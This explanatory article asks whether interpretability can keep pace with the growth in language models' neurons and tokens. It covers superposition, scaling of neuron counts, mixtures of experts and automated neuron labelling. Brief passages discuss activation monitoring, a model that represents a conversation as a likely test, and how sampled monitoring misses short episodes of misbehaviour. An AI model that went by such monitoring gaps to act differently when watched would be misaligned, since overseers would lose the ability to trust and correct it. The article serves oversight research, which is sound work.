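# Whether Interpretability Can Keep Pace with Growth in AI Models' Internal Activity

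## What a language model computes internally and what it means to explain it

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is, given what comes before it. By repeating this, it writes answers, essays and computer code. Developers set up a large network of simple arithmetic operations, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in it until the predictions are good, so nobody programs the steps that lead to a prediction. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of Claude's developer Anthropic, calls it a surprising fact that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

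Interpretability research tries to explain what a language model computes internally. Researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Larger models compute more activations for every word. Whether researchers can keep pace with this growth depends on what activations are and what would count as explaining them.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for these models. Given the input "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *How LLMs Actually Work* (0xkato, 2026), the vocabulary usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. Rare words are split into several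 tokens, but the five words here are common enough that each is probably one token. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers. In many models with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the list has 4,096 entries.

This list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The example has five positions and so five lists. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at one position, in the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), is

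$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l$$

where $h^l$ is the list after layer $l$, $a^l$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $f^l$ is what the feed-forward part adds.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At the position of "is", each head compares that position's list with the lists at all positions so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add a mix of information from those positions. Information about "capital" and "France" can therefore reach the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, operates only on the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025) and contains the neurons.

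A neuron is one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer. In a common modern design it takes two different weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, passes one of them through a curve that flattens strongly negative values to about zero, and multiplies the two results. The product is the neuron's activation for that token. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the formula for a whole layer:

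$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}^{\top}\left(\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\right)$$

Here $x$ is the list at one position, $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ hold the weights for the two sums, $\sigma$ is the curve, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron also has a fixed list of output weights in $W_{down}$. The layer multiplies that list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron with an activation near zero therefore changes almost nothing, and one with a negative activation subtracts its list. (Some authors use "neuron" for any single entry in any list of activations. The literature on labelling neurons mostly means these hidden units.)

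After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should get a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the new position.

According to Elhage and colleagues, a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries, each layer has 16,384 neurons. A model with 32 such layers has 524,288 neurons and computes about 2.6 million neuron activations for the five-token sentence, not counting the residual stream or attention.

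A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more neurons than it uses on any one token.

### Having the numbers and understanding them

When researchers "record activations", they run the model on some text and save these numbers as the model computes them. They might save the residual stream after layer 16 or the neurons of layer 20, which gives them one list of numbers per token. Whoever runs the model can inspect every neuron, connection and activation, as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out.

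But a record of activations doesn't show what they mean. It may show that a certain neuron in layer 20 had an activation of 3.1 on the token "is", but not whether the neuron has to do with geography, with verbs or with nothing a person could name. Even tiny networks can be opaque in this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of sum you do on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

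Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. This definition is demanding, but it gives researchers grounds to reject an explanation, such as a description of a neuron that sounds plausible but predicts nothing. To reach this kind of understanding, researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then test the descriptions.

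It is not obvious which parts of a model's computation to explain. One could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior, so there is no particular reason to expect any single entry of the stream to mean anything. Individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful because the feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes each neuron's axis special and may encourage concepts to line up with it. The alternative is to look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations, possibly spread over many neurons, that each stand for one concept. A "unit" is whatever a method sets out to name, be it a neuron, a feature or some other direction. A "label" is a short description in ordinary language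 of what a unit responds to or does.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Naming neurons one by one proved difficult early on because many of them looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, two neurons could store three concepts if "cat" sets their activations to (1, 0), "car" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "bread" to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs point 120 degrees apart. When several concepts are present, their pairs add up. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's pair, adds the products, and replaces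 any negative result with zero.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Cat" score | "Car" score | "Bread" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bread | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the later layer can recover any of the three perfectly from two neurons. With two at once the signals weaken, and with all three they cancel out, so the scheme is useful only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes a single neuron hard to interpret. Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, and its value is −0.5 for both a car and bread.

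Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones, even though they interfered with one another. A version without the step that removes negative values never stored more than two. They wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

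Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest needs only two neurons and two concepts. If "cat" is represented as (0.7, 0.7) and "car" as (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

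Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed superposition was widespread, which would make neurons the wrong units to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers now disagree about whether superposition is widespread. Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* took polysemantic neurons and superposition as its starting point in August 2026. Two months later, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its classic examples and that most neurons have one main function.

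### Naming units and reading activations

"Keeping pace" can refer to two different jobs. One is to label a model's units. The example model has the same 524,288 neurons whatever text it processes, so each needs to be labeled only once. The amount of labeling grows when developers build a larger model, but not when more people use the existing one. Labeling every unit successfully would approach what Turner and colleagues call an ambitious hope for the field, a description of the network that holds in every context, so that one could read it like a computer program.

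The other job is to interpret what the model is doing at a particular moment. A reading is an interpretation of the activations at one token in one run, and it reveals little about the next token. The work therefore grows with use. If someone reads every token at a single layer, a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 readings, and after about 524 such answers the readings outnumber the example model's neurons. Investigators may need to read only the few tokens where something went wrong, if they can identify them. They must also redo attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the input or each internal unit contributed to a given output, for every output.

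Labeling a model's units and reading its activity in a given run can't replace each other. Even with a complete set of labels, understanding a run requires finding which units were active and working out how they combined. A reading of one conversation can show that the model represented it as a likely test without explaining how the model detects tests in general.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models fully into interpretable components. The team's priorities now include monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey presents the change as a response to urgent safety needs, so it is not much evidence that full decomposition is impossible.

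### Four questions for every method

Methods for naming units and methods for reading activations report their results in different currencies. Four questions make them roughly comparable:

1. How many units are there to name, or how many tokens to read?
2. What does one label or one reading cost?
3. How much of the model's computation or behaviour do the labels or readings account for?
4. Are they true?

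The model's design fixes the number of neurons, but the researcher chooses the size of a feature dictionary, so a claim to have labelled every feature can be much weaker than a claim to have labelled every neuron. The cost of labelling fell once researchers turned to automated interpretability, in which a language model writes the labels and scores them. How much the labels cover and whether they are true need more explanation, because it is easy to read too much into the usual measurements.

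Coverage is the share of a model's computation or behaviour that a set of labelled units accounts for. Researchers usually measure it using loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.01 about 4.6. Researchers average this over a large body of text.

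Researchers combine loss with ablation, which means switching units off, usually by setting them to zero, and seeing what gets worse. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the strongest neuron activations in the experts the router had chosen and set the rest to zero. Loss rose by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives the number of activations kept as 320 out of 4,096.

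A small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability, which is easier to judge by comparison with weaker models. In a test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a feature dictionary's approximation of them, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Ablation also shows only that certain activations matter, so Tigges and colleagues' 7.8 percent would measure coverage in the full sense only if someone had good labels for all the neurons it is based on. Switching off neurons one at a time can also miss those that share a task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

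Researchers test whether a label is true by using it to make predictions, and some of these tests are much easier to pass than others. Tigges and colleagues gave their labels to a second model, which distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A vague label can do well on this test, since random text seldom resembles the text that activates a neuron. In a stricter test, the second model had to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most the method could have undone.

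A label can also correctly describe what makes a neuron fire but omit the neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label describes when it activates and does not mention John, so anyone searching the labels for the neurons behind that answer would miss it.

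## How fast internal activity grows with model size

Larger models compute more activations per token, but the number grows more slowly than model size. Meta's Llama 3.1 family is convenient for checking this because its three sizes share one design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the number of layers in each model and neurons in each layer, and multiplying the two gives the model's total number of neurons.

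| Model | Width of residual stream | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

The "B" stands for billions of parameters. The largest model has about 50 times the parameters of the smallest but less than 15 times the neurons. The numbers of attention heads and residual stream entries, summed over all layers, both grow at a similar rate, rising a little under 16-fold. If every label took the same effort, a team that had labelled the whole 8B model would face about 15 times as much work on the 405B model.

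### Why neurons multiply more slowly than parameters

A neuron takes up more parameters in a wider model. In the Llama design, each neuron has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights, and each list has one weight for every number in the residual stream. A neuron therefore has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 parameters in the 8B model and 3 × 16,384 = 49,152 in the 405B model. These weights make up about 70 percent of all parameters in the 8B model and 81 percent in the 405B model, so the number of parameters per neuron largely determines how many neurons a model of a given size can have.

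To get a general rule, let $d$ be the width of the residual stream, $L$ the number of layers, and $r$ the number of neurons in a layer divided by $d$. The number of neurons $N$ and the number of parameters $P$ are then

$$N = rLd, \qquad P \approx cLd^2$$

where $c$ is a constant that covers both the feed-forward weights ($3r$ of it) and the attention weights. Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper. If they keep the ratio of width to depth fixed, $L$ is proportional to $d$, so neurons grow as $d^2$ and parameters as $d^3$. Combining the two gives

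$$N \propto P^{2/3}$$

If a model's width and depth grow in proportion, its neuron count grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its parameter count, so a 50-fold increase in parameters should give between 13 and 14 times the neurons. From Llama's 8B model to its 405B model, the actual increase is 14.6 times. The prediction is close partly because Meta gave those two models almost the same ratio of width to depth, 128 and 130. The 70B model has a ratio of 102.

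Other families are less regular. The architecture table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 28 layers for both the 1.5B and the 7B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The 7B version is wider, with 4.9 times the parameters but only 2.1 times the neurons. This is close to the square-root growth that the formulas give when $L$ stays the same. If Alibaba had instead added layers at a constant width, neurons would have grown in step with parameters.

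The rule also leaves out the vocabulary tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. These tables grow only with width, and in a small model they can hold most of the parameters. *ArchSpace* (2026) includes a series of Qwen3.5-style designs with a constant ratio of width to depth, from 8 layers at width 512 to 32 layers at width 2,048. Without the tables, parameters rise 59-fold along the series, so the rule predicts 15 times the neurons, close to the actual 14. With the tables included, parameters rise only 20-fold, which makes neurons appear to grow much faster than the two-thirds rule predicts.

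### From parameters to training compute

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text. If $D$ is the number of tokens, the total compute is $C \approx 6PD$. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that developers get the most from a given amount of compute when they increase text and parameters in proportion. Under that recipe $C$ grows as $P^2$, and so

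$$N \propto P^{2/3} \propto C^{1/3}$$

A thousandfold increase in training compute would then yield ten times as many neurons.

But developers don't follow the recipe closely. Small models are cheaper to run, so training one for longer than the recipe recommends can save money overall. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the Chinchilla standard. If that means 100 times as much text per parameter, a developer with a fixed compute budget ends up with a tenth of the parameters the recipe would give, and between a fourth and a fifth of the neurons. If the degree of overtraining stays constant, the number of neurons still grows as the cube root of compute, because overtraining lowers it by the same factor at every budget. It grows more slowly if developers overtrain more each year.

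### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are a bigger problem for the rule. Developers can add experts without making the model wider or deeper. Each new neuron then adds the same number of parameters, so the total number of neurons grows in proportion to the parameters in the experts. Training compute barely changes, because each token still passes through the same number of experts.

The same architecture table lists Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with 48 layers, 128 experts per layer and 768 neurons per expert. That is about 4.7 million neurons, 70 percent as many as Llama 3.1 405B has, in a model with less than a tenth of the parameters. The router picks 8 experts per layer for each token, so each token uses only 294,912 neurons. Qwen3-8B is dense, meaning that every token passes through all its neurons, and it uses 442,368. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore has more than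 ten times as many neurons to label as Qwen3-8B but computes a third fewer neuron activations per token.

Mixtures of experts have become the dominant choice for scaling language models, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026). The two-thirds and cube-root rules are therefore poor guides to how many neurons the newest models contain. They are more useful for describing what happens when a developer scales up a dense model.

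The extra neurons may at least be easier to label. Herbst and colleagues compared experts with dense layers using k-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only a few neurons. If the classifier succeeds, those neurons carry much of the information about the concept. They found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers, and the difference grew as the router used a smaller fraction of the experts.

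Some of this apparent selectivity may come from the router. Each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons respond to less varied input. In their November 2026 post, inneratom-ai tested this on two mixtures of experts by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before. For those two models, much of the apparent selectivity seems to come from sorting the tokens and would not show up if someone judged the neurons on unsorted text.

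### How many neurons a token needs

Counting every neuron may overstate how much there is to interpret, since many neurons contribute little to any given token. Goodfire found that one model's loss rose only 2.9 percent when it kept just the strongest 7.8 percent of its expert activations. To see whether other models are as sparse, inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent or less. Seventeen of the models were dense and six were mixtures of experts, and they ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

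In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed per token fell as the models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Growth exponent |
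|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 0.24 |

The exponents in the last column are not from the study. Each is the logarithm of the rise divided by the logarithm of the ratio of nominal sizes (log 20.5 / log 100 for Gemma 3). All four are below one, which means that the number of neurons needed per token grows more slowly than the number of parameters. At Gemma 3's exponent, a model with ten times the parameters needs about 4.5 times the neurons per token.

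The two-thirds rule implies exponents below one, and the falling share lowers them further. The differences between families are harder to interpret. Each exponent is calculated from two endpoints, and Granite's largest model is only four times the size of its smallest, so a small deviation from the trend in either model could change its exponent a lot. Gemma 3 covers the widest range of sizes, but the vocabulary tables probably take up much of its smallest model, which would raise its exponent.

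Some of the rise may also come from setting the budget as a percentage of each model's loss. Larger models start with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows them a smaller absolute increase. A 2.9 percent budget allows an increase of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. Plotting the same curves with a fixed absolute budget would help test this explanation.

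Even so, complete labels would probably not make a model easy to read. With a perfect label for every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, someone who wanted to account for nearly all of its predictive ability would still have to combine about 286,000 active neurons for each token. Explaining a single answer may take far fewer. inneratom-ai credits earlier work at the research lab Transluce with showing that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model.

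They also reexamined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire had tested. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer of this model has a shared expert that processes every token. Raschka, in *Mixture of Experts*, notes that any count of active parameters must include it. Goodfire left the shared expert untouched and reported the share of neurons kept among only the other experts. When the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's procedure. This figure matches the arithmetic if the shared expert has about 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 percent.

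The 18 percent figure counts every neuron in the shared expert as necessary, though nobody had tried removing any, so it is a little unfair to Goodfire. inneratom-ai also ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest. The model then needed 12 percent of them to stay within the budget. That is more than 7.8 percent but less than the share in any of the Gemma 3 models at the ends of the range, so the correction weakens Goodfire's sparsity result but does not overturn it.

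The re-measurement also has gaps. inneratom-ai have not yet run the k-means check on this model, and they warn against assuming the same outcome, because its router depends much less on the token's identity. The study also measures only how many neurons matter. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test whether people can describe those neurons correctly. The largest model they tested has 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B, so applying the trend to frontier models means extrapolating a long way.

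### Capability without more neurons

People often use training compute to measure how advanced an AI model is, and for much of the field's history this worked reasonably well. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news publication Transformer, each new GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue this pattern, but OpenAI broke with it in 2025.

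Anthropic's models have also needed less compute than outsiders assumed. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far less, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

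Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A Claude model at the 10²⁶ limit would have used 2.6 times as many, which under the cube-root rule means about 40 percent more neurons. Larger training runs therefore need not account for much of the progress between 2024 and 2026. Claude's actual neuron count is unknown because Anthropic doesn't publish its designs, and a mixture of experts could have many more neurons than this estimate.

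Kaplan attributes the difference to algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of the two by training small models on each combination of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data, which adds no neurons to a model, made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, about a four-millionth of what Llama 3.1 405B took, and they suspect that data quality matters less at larger scales.

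A model can therefore become much more capable while the number of neurons to label stays the same. But it may not stay as easy to understand, because the same neurons have to support more abilities and may represent far more concepts than there are neurons. Labels also go out of date when a developer retrains a model, even if its dimensions don't change.

Pretraining loss tracks some of this progress better than compute does. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Radar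 Digital reports that the uncertainty range is four to ten times, and measures of the models' capabilities show no matching acceleration.

Loss can fall faster without the number of neurons growing faster. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with a series of larger training runs. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is true. If it is right, some of the drop in loss came from scale, and the newer models may well have more neurons. But we can't tell from the loss curve alone whether the drop came mostly from better algorithms and data, in which case the newer models may have hardly any more neurons.

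Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about using loss as a limit on AI development. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large.

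Reinforcement learning ordinarily adjusts the weights of an existing network, so it too can raise capability without adding a neuron.

The choice of measure matters in practice because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss data as part of a proposal to slow down. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought loss a much better basis for these limits than compute, since so much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. But neither loss nor compute measures how much there is to interpret. Two models with the same loss could differ tenfold in their number of neurons, and one could produce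 a thousand times as many tokens per task.

### Long agent runs

The number of tokens to interpret is probably now growing faster than the number of neurons. A 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B involves about 459 million neuron activations. If the same model works as an agent and processes a million tokens while it searches files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes, it computes about 459 billion. Researchers would have no new neurons to label in the longer run, but they would have a thousand times as many tokens to analyze. By comparison, moving from the 8B to the 405B model multiplies the number of neurons by less than 15.

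Direct figures on how many tokens agents process worldwide are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates from chip sales and performance data that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Actual use may have grown faster or slower than capacity. If the compute in the largest dense training runs also grew 2.6-fold a year, the number of neurons would grow about 1.4-fold a year under the cube-root rule.

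*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that reasoning models can cost less per token than older models and still cost more to use, because they generate more tokens. The length of the tasks agents can finish is also growing. In early 2026 it was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, as the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* discusses. METR measures that length by how long the task takes a person, so a tenfold increase doesn't have to mean ten times the tokens. An efficient agent might do a day of human work in fairly few steps.

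Growth in the number of tokens doesn't by itself make interpretation unaffordable. If a program can read a token's activations for a fixed fraction of the cost of producing the token, a developer can keep reading the same share of tokens for the same share of spending as use grows. But people can't check the readings at that rate. Sampling reduces the number they have to check, but it works badly for rare events. Someone who reads a random one in every thousand tokens has only 1,000 readings to check in a million-token run, but will miss a 50-token episode of misbehaviour about 95 percent of the time.

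## Labelling every neuron with another model, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1

A person can read the texts that activate a neuron and write a label in a few minutes, but even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

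### Explain, simulate, score

The method has three steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* gives the example of a neuron that GPT-4 labelled as firing on "movies, characters, and entertainment", which shows how the steps fit together.

OpenAI first ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picked the five that produced the neuron's highest activations, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 then received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on it, and wrote a short label.

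In the second step, GPT-4 saw only the label and some new text, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token as a number from 0 to 10. In the third, a program compared the guesses with the real activations. Here is a single short sentence with made-up numbers:

| Token | The | new | Batman | film | opens | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from the label | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

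The score is the correlation between the two rows. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ the simulated one, and a bar marks an average, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}} = \frac{63}{\sqrt{79.5 \times 72}} \approx 0.83$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means they are unrelated. Doubling every guess would leave the score unchanged, so the label only has to predict the neuron's relative activity across tokens. The score covers all the tokens in ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The random excerpts lower the scores of labels so broad that they predict activity everywhere.

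In a stricter test, the team also replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and compared the resulting change in GPT-2's output probabilities with the change when the neuron was fixed at its average value. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that this test cost too much to run widely, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

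### How good GPT-4's labels were

Most of the labels predicted very little. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151. In most layers, the most common scores were close to zero. OpenAI counted a neuron as well explained if its label scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's summary of the work, which shares its title, reports over 1,000 such neurons, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the number as 1,700, or about 0.6 percent. Most of the best-scoring neurons were in the early layers, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained ones "not very interesting".

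Larger explainer models wrote better labels, but the gains came slowly and GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores fell sharply as the labelled model grew. This was the most discouraging result for keeping pace, since a larger model would have more neurons to label and worse labels. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

Neurons may also have been the wrong units to label. In one experiment, the researchers started from a random direction in layer 10's activations, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure searches for directions that are easy to label, so it doesn't show how much of the layer's behavior such directions could account for.

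Even the highest-scoring labels were unreliable. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences written to expose errors. When a label predicted that a neuron would fire, the neuron fired 64 percent of the time, and the labels predicted only half of the cases in which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in another sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, labels that GPT-4 scored higher were no more accurate.

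The scoring method makes such errors easy to miss. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $q$ of the training texts mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

With one text in a thousand, the random excerpts would expose the error about 0.5 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels could locate the neurons behind a behaviour. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced some neurons' activations with those from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the concept worked far better, so the labels had missed some of the neurons that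 mattered. But no single neuron was enough to change an answer, which has more to do with how GPT-2 distributes computation across neurons than with how the labels were worded.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) identifies a different problem with the scores. For 400 of the neurons, it tested a rule that uses neither the label nor the text and predicts activity on every token of the five top excerpts and none elsewhere. The rule averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't told which excerpts were the top ones, so it could not have used this rule. Still, the comparison shows that a label can score fairly well by separating the top excerpts from the random ones, without predicting which words in them activate the neuron.

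The labels did contain some information, though. When Chen used Jev, a commercial model built to choose among fixed answers, as the simulator, the average score was 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones.

### Cheaper and better labels

OpenAI described its procedure as "quite compute intensive". Part of that compute went to processing long prompts, which listed an activation after every token. Lee and colleagues instead showed the plain text followed by a list of the most activating words, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Labels by the weaker GPT-3.5 improved, and those by GPT-4 stayed about as good. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features from sparse autoencoders for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

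In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce published labels for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A neuron's positive and negative activations may mean different things. One neuron, for example, activated most positively on mentions of the east, such as the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers, and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest. Transluce therefore labelled each sign separately, for a total of 917,504 labels.

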